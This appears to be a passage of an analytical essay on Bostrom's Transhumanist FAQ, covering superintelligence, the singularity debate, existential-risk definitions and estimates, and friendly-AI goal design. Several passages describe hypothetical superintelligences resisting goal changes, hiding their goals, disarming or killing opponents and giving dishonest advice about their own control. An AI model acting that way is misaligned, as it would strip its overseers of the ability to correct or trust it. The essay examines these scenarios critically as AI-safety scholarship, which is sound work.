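### Three routes to the software

Bostrom found it harder to say how long the software would take. In the first approach he considered, neuroscientists might discover how the brain is organised and what rules it uses to learn, and programmers could then implement the same algorithms on a computer. The superintelligence would have to grow by learning from experience, as a human infant does, so the programmers would not specify it completely.

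Another approach would combine classical AI with genetic algorithms, which make random changes to candidate programs and keep the most successful ones, much as natural selection does. The result might not closely resemble a human brain. At the opposite extreme, someone might upload a particular person's intellect, then accelerate and enhance it. In 1998 Bostrom had mentioned uploading as a way to get weak superintelligence and as a personal ambition of transhumanists, but not in his discussion of the software problem.

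The leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are closest to the first route. They are very large neural networks. Developers train them to predict enormous quantities of text and other data, mostly made by people, and then reward them for successful answers and actions. Bostrom was right that learning would replace detailed programming of what a system knows and how it should solve each problem.

Bostrom was less accurate about where the learning method would come from. Neural networks are loosely inspired by the brain, but engineers developed the training methods largely by finding out what worked on computers, without waiting for neuroscientists to discover the brain's own learning rules. The systems also learn very differently from an infant, who acquires language from far fewer words while moving about and handling objects. Their similarity to humans comes mainly from human training data,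 not from a copied brain design as Bostrom expected.

Classical AI and genetic algorithms have played a secondary role, and uploading remains far off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has about 100 billion, according to the FAQ. Bostrom himself says that uploading needs more than a wiring diagram. The scan would probably also have to record how strong and stable each connection is, and scientists would need a working model of every type of neuron.

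The statistician I. J. Good had also predicted, nearly forty years before the FAQ, that neural networks would come first. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) believed that such a machine was "most likely to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry". He declined to guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

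Vinge suggested in 1998 how software might fail altogether. Its maximum effectiveness might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness, an idea he jokingly called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Each doubling of computing power would then add the same fixed amount to software's effectiveness, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in software. Vinge did not claim that this was true, but he proposed a way to tell. He would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers kept using deterministic methods, but he thought the singularity was probably on its way if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods for their most powerful systems.

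He thought that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Neural networks began to dominate speech and image recognition in about 2012, near the end of that period. This is evidence against the particular failure he had in mind, but learning systems may still have limits of their own.

### The last invention and Good's proviso

The claim that superintelligence might be the last invention humans need to make also comes from Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design an even better one. He concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that the machine would leave human intelligence far behind.

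Good had described this process even earlier, in 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments. The timeline also includes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

Good made his claim about the last invention conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom left this condition out of the corresponding sentence in both versions of the FAQ. Changing "is" to "may be" in 2003 made the sentence less certain but did not restore the condition. A reader could take "may be" to mean that the machine might not be clever enough to do all the remaining inventing, whereas Good was concerned that it might be clever enough and still not cooperate.

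Bostrom raises the problem in the next paragraph, where he asks about benefit and harm. He treats control as a task for people to work on before the machine exists. Good's wording leaves part of that task to the machine, which is risky because only an already cooperative machine would give honest advice about controlling itself. The FAQ is more sensible on this point, even though it dropped the warning.

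Good also saw the danger very differently. His paper began with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Vinge, who quoted Good at length, complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

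### The singularity

The FAQ has a separate answer on the singularity, a hypothetical time when technology advances so fast that the world might change almost beyond recognition within months, days or even hours. Bostrom thinks the most likely cause is intelligence that rapidly improves itself. Smarter systems could design even smarter ones, and do it faster than the original human designers could. He attributes this feedback loop scenario to Vinge and does not commit transhumanists to it.

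Whether the loop produces an explosion depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose a machine takes a year to design a successor that works twice as fast, and each redesign requires the same amount of work. The next redesign takes six months, the one after that takes three, and an endless series would fit into two years if there were no physical limits. If each redesign requires twice as much work as the last, every one takes a year, so speed keeps doubling but the doublings don't come any faster. If the work more than doubles each time, each redesign takes longer than the last. Bostrom describes the loop but gives no reason to expect one of these cases rather than another.

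The mailing list debated the subject soon after Bostrom posted his draft. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, including Bostrom, and Vinge replied to them. An open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

Vinge claimed that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technology continued to progress for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. In 1993 he had said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He considered very rapid change a plausible side effect, but he did not mean that anything would literally become infinite, despite the mathematical associations of the word "singularity".

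This settled part of the dispute. In *Singularity*, a message of 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean that the future would be unknowable. His main objection was now about speed. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster, and he replied that economic history did not show this. Growth had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on the growth rate.

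Hanson's examples show that there is no simple link between processor speed and growth. They are weaker evidence about machines that can do all the work of research, because until such machines exist, people have to do whatever computers cannot, and human speed limits the whole process. His objection still puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts change within days. Experiments and factories also take time, however fast the designers think.

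The participants disagreed more deeply about whether humans could understand a superintelligence. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge had no decisive reply. He still felt intuitively that humans could not, but he increasingly found a "more level-headed view" plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person but have extraordinarily good intuition because it could draw on vast unconscious processes.

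Bostrom had also argued in the debate that humans could understand superhuman minds. The FAQ reflects this in its most useful point about the singularity, that unpredictability is "logically distinct from abruptness" and needs its own argument. A change can be abrupt but predictable, as when a dam bursts and floods the land engineers expected, or gradual but unpredictable, as when a language changes over centuries.

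The distinction matters for how to make superintelligence beneficial. If people could know nothing about the world after its arrival, they could not judge which preparations might help. If the change is merely fast, they can still prepare, but they must do so beforehand because they may have little time to correct mistakes.

Vinge expected a very fast transition to superintelligence, though he was not certain of it, and hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. He worried most about a fast transition during an arms race. He imagined two states with military programmes, each convinced that the first to create a superintelligence would win for good. In the final hours of the race, they would spy on each other with ever better technology and take very large risks. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

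## Existential risk and the estimate of its probability

Vinge's "real extinction event" would be the clearest case of what the FAQ calls an existential risk. Bostrom defines existential risks as events that would wipe out intelligent life or "permanently and drastically cripple its potential". He contrasts them with endurable or limited risks, such as car crashes, floods, volcanic eruptions, reactor meltdowns and carcinogens in the air, which may kill the people exposed to them but leave humanity able to recover. A disaster is therefore existential if its damage to humanity is permanent, and the number of deaths matters only if it affects the chance of recovery.

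The definition covers extinction, which is the simpler case, and also disasters that people survive but that permanently ruin their prospects. Most disagreements about the concept are about the second kind.

### The classification of 2002

Bostrom took the definition, with small changes of wording, from a paper he had published the year before. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly:

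| Who is affected | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Theft of a car | Death |
| A local group | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| All of humanity | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A terminal outcome either kills its victims or harms them so badly that they can never live the sort of life they aspire to. A life sentence is terminal for a prisoner in this second sense, and the same idea applies to humanity.

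By this standard, a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years are both endurable global risks. Bostrom insists that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods still object, in The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, that this way of thinking makes genocide less important than mass extinction. The table itself does not rank the two, but Bostrom invites the criticism by calling the worst wars and epidemics in history "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

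He also divided existential risks into four kinds:

- In a bang, an accident or a deliberate act suddenly wipes out intelligent life.
- In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. A world government might halt technological progress and use surveillance or mind control to stay in power forever.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. One uploaded mind might make itself superintelligent and prevent anyone else from uploading.
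- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value. Minds that copy themselves quickly might outcompete any that spend resources on play.

The 2003 answer leaves out the four names and most of the examples. The cuts make it easier to read but hide how much the scheme depends on transhumanism, because Bostrom had defined every kind of risk except the bang by reference to posthumanity. He does not define "potential" in the FAQ.

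### Survivors and steady worlds

A nuclear war that destroyed every industrial society but left millions of survivors would be an endurable disaster if their descendants eventually rebuilt, even after thousands of years, and an existential one if they never could. Nobody alive just after the war could know which it was. In 2002 Bostrom suggested that the descendants might fail because earlier generations may have used up the coal, oil and minerals that a primitive society could easily reach, although surviving records of lost technology would help.

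A few years later, Bostrom (2009) was more confident about recovery. In *The Future of Humanity*, he found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but never reverse. He suggested that groups in quarantine could save the species even if a pandemic killed 95% of the world's population. Of the 6.6 billion people he counts, 330 million would remain, well above the 200 million he gives for the year 1. That would be enough people to rebuild a civilisation, though they might lack the resources.

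In 2002 Bostrom classed "technological arrest", in which becoming posthuman proves too difficult, as a crunch. By that classification, a peaceful and prosperous world in which humanity kept its present bodies and minds for a billion years would be an existential disaster, even if nobody in it ever noticed that anything had gone wrong.

The FAQ offers a way to soften this result. When Bostrom estimates the total probability, he asks whether disaster will strike before people "get the opportunity to become posthuman". If everyone could become posthuman and chose not to, they would still have had the opportunity. Elsewhere in the FAQ, he defends the right to remain unenhanced. People would never get the opportunity if the technology were impossible or a government banned it forever. The wording does not settle how to classify a case in which one generation freely declines and so closes the option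 to all later ones.

### Why these risks need special attention

Bostrom begins his case for giving existential risks special attention by arguing that they are recent. For most of history, he writes, there were no significant ones, or at least none that people could do anything about. In 2002 he identified the first atomic bomb test as the first man-made existential risk, because there was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists later established that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as a risk because people have to act on what they can reasonably believe at the time. By the same reasoning, some risks on his lists may also turn out to have been impossible.

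If the risks are recent, people have had little time to develop laws, customs or instincts for dealing with them. They also cannot learn in the usual way, by suffering a disaster and preventing the next one. Engineers can improve reactors after a meltdown, but no one would be left to learn from extinction, and the survivors of a permanent collapse could not use what they learned. Bostrom concludes that people must foresee existential disasters and pay to prevent them.

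Bostrom goes too far if he means that experience is no help. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 killed very few people, but it frightened the American and Soviet governments into setting up a direct line between their leaders. Bostrom himself recommended in 2002 that governments monitor diseases and stockpile medicines, measures they had learned from ordinary epidemics. But experience cannot provide a record of how often existential disasters happen, which makes their probability very hard to estimate.

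His final premise is that reducing existential risk is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it, including people who contributed nothing. Suppose a state receives 5% of the worldwide benefit B of a safety measure but must pay the whole cost C. If it considers only its own interests, it acts when

0.05 × B > C, or B > 20 × C

If a measure costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world, a state that receives 5% of the benefit gains only $5 billion and will refuse to pay for it. A state that received 25% would pay for any measure whose benefit to the world was more than four times its cost, so large countries have more reason to act alone than small ones.

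Twenty states with equal shares could solve the problem by paying $500 million each and receiving $5 billion each. But a state that expects the other nineteen to go ahead without it can keep its $500 million and still receive the $5 billion. If every state reasons this way, none of them pays, which is known as the free-rider problem.

Future generations widen the gap because they would benefit from prevention but cannot contribute to it. In 2002 Bostrom noted that the harm of an existential disaster is far greater if it includes the welfare of people not yet born. If 99% of the benefit goes to future generations and the state's living citizens receive 5% of the rest, a state that cares only about those citizens will not act unless the total benefit exceeds 2,000 times the cost.

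Bostrom bases the moral duty he ascribes to transhumanists on this calculation. The arithmetic explains why self-interest is not enough, but the duty also depends on the premise that people owe something to strangers and later generations. Many moral views accept that premise, but Bostrom does not argue for it. The calculation also assumes that one state's money can buy the reduction in risk. If a careless laboratory anywhere in the world could cause the disaster, a careful state cannot buy safety by spending more at home.

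### The gravest risks

Bostrom expects the gravest existential risks of the coming decades to be "of our own making". Humans have already survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years. According to the estimate he used in 2002, an asteroid at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. An asteroid would probably have to be several times larger to cause extinction.

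He does not treat this record as conclusive, because even if natural disasters had sterilised most Earth-like planets, people would still find themselves on one of the exceptions, with a long history of survival behind them.

The FAQ lists destructive nanotechnology, biological warfare, artificial intelligence with hostile or indifferent goals, nuclear war, and "something unknown" as existential risks. In 2002 Bostrom had ranked the possible "bangs" roughly by probability, starting with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, then nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humans live, badly programmed superintelligence, and engineered disease. He left the simulation scenario out of the FAQ without explanation.

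Bostrom warns that genetic engineering will make better biological weapons possible as well as better medicines. He asks what would have happened if HIV had been as contagious as the common cold. Untreated HIV kills almost everyone it infects, but it spreads slowly. He fears that a growing number of people might soon be able to engineer a microbe that is both deadly and highly contagious.

His evidence is a 2002 experiment in which researchers at Stony Brook made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without using any natural virus. Mice injected with it became paralysed and died. Destroying every sample of a virus may therefore no longer eradicate it if someone has the sequence. (Stony Brook is part of the State University of New York, but the FAQ calls it "New York University at Stony Brook".)

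The experiment is weaker evidence for Bostrom's further claim that "anybody with some basic expertise" and access to a laboratory will be able to do the same. Eckard Wimmer, who led the team, had studied poliovirus for decades, and the team copied an existing virus that already had a vaccine. Designing a virus that could end humanity would be much harder.

The 2002 paper gives an example more directly related to new diseases. Australian researchers were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice, and accidentally created a form of mousepox with 100% mortality. It killed even half of the vaccinated mice. The researchers published their results, and Bostrom doubted that anyone could contain such information in an open research programme.

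Even a disease that kills everyone it infects has to reach everyone to cause extinction. Bostrom's point about quarantine suggests some groups would escape, unless the disease spread widely before anybody noticed it. A biological attack could easily be one of the worst events in history and still be endurable in his sense.

In the FAQ, Bostrom judges that the nuclear arsenals of 2003 were probably too small to kill all humans. He still lists nuclear war as an existential risk because future arms races could produce larger arsenals, and because it is "not completely certain" that the survivors of a collapse could rebuild a civilisation capable of growth. The world has considerably fewer nuclear weapons today than in 2003, although China has been adding to its arsenal.

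He had been more alarmed in 2002. He pointed out that scientists did not understand the climatic effects of a large nuclear war well, and that the world had about 2,000 tons of plutonium, roughly ten times the amount in warheads. He thought a war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, but an all-out war between the United States and Russia would be, because "it suffices that we can't be sure" that humanity would survive. This standard is too low because almost nothing about such a war is certain. The judgment should depend on how likely extinction or permanent collapse would be.

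Bostrom's last entry, "something unknown," rests on a historical argument. A list of man-made existential risks written in 1903 would have missed the other four, because nobody knew of them yet, and people came to understand several of them clearly only in the twenty years before 2003. It would therefore be surprising if the 2003 list were the first complete one.

This is a good reason to leave some probability for unknown dangers, but it does not indicate how much. Discoveries also rule out suspected dangers, as they did with the burning atmosphere, and can provide new defences. A government cannot prepare specifically for a threat nobody has thought of. It can only support measures that help against many threats, such as research and international cooperation.

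### The 20% estimate

Bostrom concludes that it would be "unduly optimistic" to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 20%, and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He acknowledges a large subjective element in the estimate and adds that people's actions can raise or lower the probability. Even so, his claim is stronger than a personal estimate of 20%, because it implies that anyone who thinks the probability is 10% is mistaken.

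In 2002 his minimum was 25%, and he does not explain the change. The two figures may be consistent, because the FAQ counts only disasters that happen before people can become posthuman, while the earlier figure also includes whimpers, which come afterwards. He may also have wanted a more cautious number for a shared document.

Neither text contains a calculation. In the paper, Bostrom describes a direct method: assign a probability to each possible disaster, then subtract their sum from one to get the chance of success. Five risks of 5% each would add up to 25% if no two could happen together. If they were independent, the total would be about 23%, because the chance of escaping all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. At 1% each, the total would be about 5% in either case. The result depends almost entirely on the individual probabilities, and Bostrom publishes none of them, so readers cannot check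 his total.

Bostrom also considers indirect arguments, which rely on general features of the world instead of guesses about particular technologies. One is that, since there is no sign of extraterrestrial life, at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must be extremely improbable. If that step is still ahead of humanity, most civilisations at humanity's level probably destroy themselves. But the step may just as well be in the past, for example at the origin of life, so he thinks little can be concluded from the argument for now. It would become much more worrying if someone found life that arose independently on another planet.

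The Doomsday argument starts from the number of people born so far, about 100 billion. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that both seem equally likely. If a person alive today is in effect a random choice from everyone who will ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 2 on the smaller total and 1 in 2,000 on the larger. Being born this early would then make the smaller total a thousand times more likely than the larger one. Bostrom thinks the reasoning may be sound in theory but that applying it to humanity's actual situation is a mistake.

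Bostrom puts more trust in his own simulation argument, which holds that at least one of three things is true: humanity will almost certainly never become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisations run large numbers of simulations of people like their ancestors, or people today are almost certainly living in such a simulation. Anyone who rejects the last two must accept the first. The argument narrows the range of hopeful futures but does not estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe.

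Bostrom called the 25% figure his "subjective opinion". He added that even a probability of about 1% would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake. His case for research is therefore much stronger than his case for the figure, since the research would still be worthwhile if the figure were twenty times too high.

Other well-known estimates come from the philosophers John Leslie and Toby Ord and the astronomer Martin Rees. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists in various risks argued for months with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events.

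| Source | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Human extinction | Five centuries | 30% |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | No limit | At least 25% |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Existential disaster | Until humans can become posthuman | At least 20% |
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilisation | 21st century | At least 50% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | The next century | 1 in 6 |
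| Median specialist, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 6% |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 1% |

These estimates measure different outcomes and cover different periods. Bostrom reported Rees's figure in 2009 as the chance that humanity would not survive the century, but Rees had written about whether present civilisation would survive, and humanity might outlive its collapse. If the risk stayed constant, Leslie's 30% over five centuries would be about 7% per century, which is lower than Ord's 1 in 6. Ord's figure would grow to about 60% over five centuries.

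Leslie based his estimate partly on the Doomsday argument, so readers who agree with Bostrom about that argument have reason to give the estimate less weight. Bostrom also suggested in 2009 that publication bias might explain the alarming figures, because scholars who consider the threat severe are more likely to write books about it. The tournament partly avoids this problem, since superforecasters do not choose their questions out of concern for human survival. Their median estimate was one sixth of the specialists', and months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

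AI researchers, when asked about their own field, gave an answer similar to the specialists'. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity.

None of this directly refutes the FAQ, since Bostrom set no date and included disasters that people survive. But if the superforecasters are roughly right, most of his 20% must come from later centuries or from disasters short of extinction. His claim that any lower figure would be unduly optimistic is hard to defend when so many informed people disagree.

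### The dispute over "potential"

The 20% includes the risk that humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. Readers who do not want a posthuman future may reasonably leave that part out. Critics argue that researchers should not define existential risk this way.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) judged existing approaches to studying existential risk "not yet fit for purpose". In a later version (2024), they trace the usual definitions of existential risk to three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that posthuman lives could be far better than present ones. Total utilitarianism seeks the greatest sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. Strong longtermism gives priority, at least in some situations, to effects on the distant future. Together, these beliefs imply that it would be a disaster of the worst kind if humans lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without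 much new technology.

Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree. They cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. They accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they object to so small a group deciding what counts as the worst outcome for everyone.

CAPAS, a centre for apocalyptic studies at Heidelberg University, makes the broader complaint that the 2002 definition turns any social or political tendency that hinders techno-utopian ends into an existential risk. This is an exaggeration, because the definition requires harm that is both permanent and drastic. A ten-year moratorium on a technology would not qualify unless it led to something much worse.

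The FAQ also states its values openly, in its title. Cremer and Kemp credit Bostrom for his openness and worry more about later definitions that sound neutral. Ord, for example, defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He understands this potential as the whole range of possible futures, so nobody has to choose the best one yet. He argues that humanity should first make itself safe and then take time for a "Long Reflection" on what it wants.

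Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot identify threats to humanity's potential without knowing what that potential is. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which adopts Ord's definition, counts technological stagnation among the disasters it covers, so in practice the neutral wording produces much the same list as Bostrom's. Ord's approach works well for an asteroid, which would remove almost every future that anyone wants, but less well when safety requires choosing between futures. For example, slowing a technology could reduce one danger but postpone benefits that transhumanists consider essential.

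One simple solution is to drop "potential". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes using "existential risk" primarily to mean the risk of human extinction, because writers on AI often confuse different kinds of harm. Cremer and Kemp likewise want researchers to study extinction risk separately from the question of which futures are good.

Extinction is clearer than lost potential, but it also needs a careful definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity must die out eventually, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. She adds that even premature extinction need not be one if humans evolve into, or give way to, other beings with equally valuable lives. If a superintelligence killed every human and carried on by itself, intelligent life would not be extinct, so the FAQ's definition would cover this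 case only if the machine's future were a drastic loss of potential. The definition therefore needs the word "potential", which critics want to remove, to cover one of Bostrom's main examples.

An extinction-only definition also leaves out a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a nuclear war after which people live at subsistence level forever. Greaves therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Expected value is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, all added together. In simplified form, an event is an existential catastrophe if

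V₀ − V₁ > α × (V₀ − Vₓ)

V₀ is the expected value of the future without the event, and V₁ is the expected value if the event happens. Vₓ is the value if humanity immediately and painlessly dies out. The fraction α is deliberately vague, and Greaves suggests that either 50% or 90% would be reasonable.

Suppose that V₀ is 80 and Vₓ is 0. A nuclear war from which people would probably recover might reduce the expected value to 60, a loss of a quarter. That is too small to meet the definition, although the war would still carry some existential risk. A dictatorship with little chance of ever ending might reduce the expected value to 5, a loss of 94%, which is large enough on either threshold. The definition requires only probabilities, so it also works immediately after a disaster, when nobody can know whether the disaster is permanent.

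Greaves suggests using probabilities that measure what an event would cause, setting aside any bad news it merely reveals. She imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, while its subjects still hope for freedom. When they discover the truth, they become far more pessimistic, but the discovery does not cause the catastrophe.

Greaves's definition leaves open how much each possible future is worth. A steady world of ordinary humans would be an existential catastrophe to a transhumanist who believes that 99% of the expected value lies in posthuman futures, because nearly all of that value would be lost, but it would fall far short of one to someone who puts only 10% there. Not everyone accepts extinction as the benchmark either. Greaves notes that premature extinction is not clearly very bad under some theories of population ethics, and that a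 few people would welcome it for the sake of other animals. But even they might regard a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe, which is one reason she wants a concept broader than extinction.

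## Why a superintelligent machine would need benevolent goals

In the FAQ, Bostrom sees no threat to human existence in the AI systems of 2003 or their near-term successors. The danger he describes begins with superintelligence and depends on the machine's goals. He sets it out in two places: the list of existential risks in answer 3.3, and the end of answer 3.9, on whether posthumans or superintelligent machines would threaten people who aren't augmented. Together, the passages make this argument:

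1. A superintelligence might become very powerful, because it would plan better than people do and could quickly develop new technologies.
2. Its goals would depend on how people designed it.
3. If those goals amounted to hostility or indifference to human welfare, the machine could cause human extinction.
4. The makers of a superintelligence must therefore give it humane goals, with friendliness to humans at the top.

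### How well the text supports the argument

The claim about power has the best support, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence already includes superhuman scientific creativity and social skills. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) added that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival. It might develop weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power, and it could kill its opponents, change their minds or block their interference. He also thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, leaving nobody else time to catch up. He offered little evidence for that speed except his impression that reaching human-level AI is much harder than going on from there.

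Bostrom assumes in the FAQ that a machine's goals depend on its design, and he argues for this in the paper. He writes that people rarely make willing slaves, but a superintelligence could want only to serve humanity and have no wish to rebel. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) attributes the human tendency to abuse power to evolution. A machine would lack both that tendency and sympathy for people unless its design or training produced them.

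The FAQ gives no argument for its step from indifference to extinction. Bostrom had been more explicit on the Extropians list on 28 February 1999, when he described AIs that evolve selfish values, care nothing for human welfare, and annihilate the human species while taking its resources. Even without hating anyone, a machine could take the land, energy and raw materials that people need and use them for something else.

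Bostrom concludes that the creator of a superintelligent machine must make sure it has "humane inclinations" and no "psychopathic tendencies". The second phrase is misleading, because a psychopath lacks something that most humans have, whereas a machine could be completely indifferent to people and still work exactly as its designers planned. Bostrom himself warns in his paper that people misunderstand superintelligence when they imagine it as humanlike.

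### The calculating machine and the paperclips

In 2002 Bostrom gave an example of how a harmless-looking goal could lead to everyone's death. People tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He describes the mistake as treating a subgoal, which an agent wants only as a means, as a supergoal, which it wants for its own sake. The person who asked wanted the solution as a small part of a good life and would have given it up to stay alive, but the machine has the solution as its supergoal and no other goal to weigh against it.

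A machine whose only goal is to answer a question correctly has no reason to stop once it has an answer, because it can always become a little more certain that the answer is right. If it is 99.9% sure, a computer the size of a planet might make it 99.99% sure.

Yudkowsky discussed nearly the same case in 2001, using the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, as the problem. He imagined a sceptic using the case to attack a one-paragraph definition of friendly behaviour. He replied that the story alarms people only because they already know the behaviour is unfriendly. People make such judgments using complicated mental abilities, and an AI that fully understood those abilities might not need a perfect definition. This answer is incomplete, because a machine could understand exactly why people would object and still carry on calculating. Much of Yudkowsky's book-length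 document is therefore about how to make an AI want to act on what it understands.

The paperclip example has become much better known. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal and convert the earth, then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. He uses the example first to show that a very intelligent machine could have a completely arbitrary goal, and later to illustrate what could happen if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing the goal system.

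Both examples show that intelligence does not guarantee benevolence, but they do not show how likely such an accident is. Bostrom does not say what programming error would produce a paperclip maker. Programmers might notice the paperclip goal in a weaker prototype and correct it, though they would be less likely to do so if the machine improved very quickly or hid its goal.

### Friendliness as the top goal

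In answer 3.9, Bostrom proposes "a clear goal structure that has friendliness to humans as its top goal". He refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which he dates to 2003, although Yudkowsky formally launched version 1.0 on 15 June 2001. The Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had invited comments on a draft that spring.

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, even after it can make plans in the real world and has perhaps improved far beyond the human level. The term describes how an AI behaves, so its designers need not copy human feelings of friendship. He ruled out any method that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a method would eventually fail as the AI improved.

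In his model, an AI has one mental image of how the world is and another of how it should be, and it chooses actions it predicts will lead to the desired state. Each action or intermediate goal is desirable to the extent that it serves a higher goal. In a simple diagram, the AI acts because acting scores 23.75 and not acting scores 8.94.

Where friendliness ranks among an AI's goals matters a great deal. Suppose an AI plans to build a larger computer to help cure diseases, and the only suitable site is an occupied hospital. If friendliness is its highest goal, demolishing the hospital would defeat the purpose of the computer, but if computing is its highest goal, the AI would consider the patients only if they could interfere with the project.

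A top goal must also last, because a superintelligence could rewrite its own program. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argues that a friendly machine would not deliberately stop being friendly, just as a true friend would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. A machine whose top goal is X would judge a switch to Y by its effect on X, and would reject the switch if it made X less likely.

He had developed this argument in early 1999 while defending the newly released FAQ. Billy Brown, a subscriber to the Extropians list, objected to what he read as a suggestion that people should program posthumans to follow a moral code. Brown called this mind control and thought it would not work forever on intelligent beings who could modify themselves. His description is hostile, but it is evidence that the 1999 version already contained something about instilling values.

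Bostrom replied that parents have a responsibility to give their children good values. Before a superintelligence exists, its makers have nobody's rights to violate, because they are only choosing which possible person to create. The comparison is imperfect, since children can reject what their parents teach them, while Bostrom expected that a posthuman would never want to reject its values. On whether the values would last, he said that a being by definition does not want to change its fundamental values.

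Yudkowsky objected that people change their fundamental values whenever they change religion. On 3 March Bostrom answered with an imaginary robot called RatioBot, which lives on a computer screen. It has a list that gives a number to every possible state of its world. It simulates every sequence of ten moves and carries out the one that leads to the highest number. A slightly smarter model looks further ahead and sets intermediate goals. These goals can change as the robot plans, but the list is fundamental, and the robot has no reason to edit it.

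The day before, Yudkowsky had denied that any part of a mind is both unchanging and given the highest priority in choosing goals. He may well have been right about humans. Bostrom allowed that human values can change, for example at puberty, but not through rational choice. On his account, a convert has either corrected a factual belief or changed through something other than reasoning. This makes his claim almost impossible to refute, and at one point he was tempted to define a fundamental value as "a preference that you would not want to change". By 2003 he accepted that a human being might have no top goal, and took this as a reason to build a superintelligence with an explicit top goal.

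The argument is sound for a machine built like RatioBot, but it covers only deliberate changes to the machine's goals. Programming errors and damaged memory could still alter them. Yudkowsky therefore wanted friendliness to survive "any number of programming errors" and stray radiation that flips bits in the hardware.

A machine with a bad goal, such as making paperclips, would protect that goal for the same reason that a friendly machine would protect its friendliness, so people could not count on correcting a mistake afterwards. Yudkowsky told designers to assume that they had to build the first version without any unrecoverable errors.

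### A machine that serves a few people

In answer 3.3, Bostrom is also concerned that people might build the first superintelligence to serve one person or a small group, such as its programmers or the corporation that commissioned it. He counts this as an existential risk even if nobody dies, because it would permanently destroy a great part of humanity's potential and leave at most a tiny fraction of humans to enjoy the benefits of becoming posthuman.

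He does not explain why the arrangement would be permanent, but his other arguments suggest a reason. Human dictators grow old, and they depend on soldiers and officials who may stop obeying. A superintelligence could replace the soldiers and officials and might let its masters live indefinitely. If its top goal were to obey them, it would not want to change sides.

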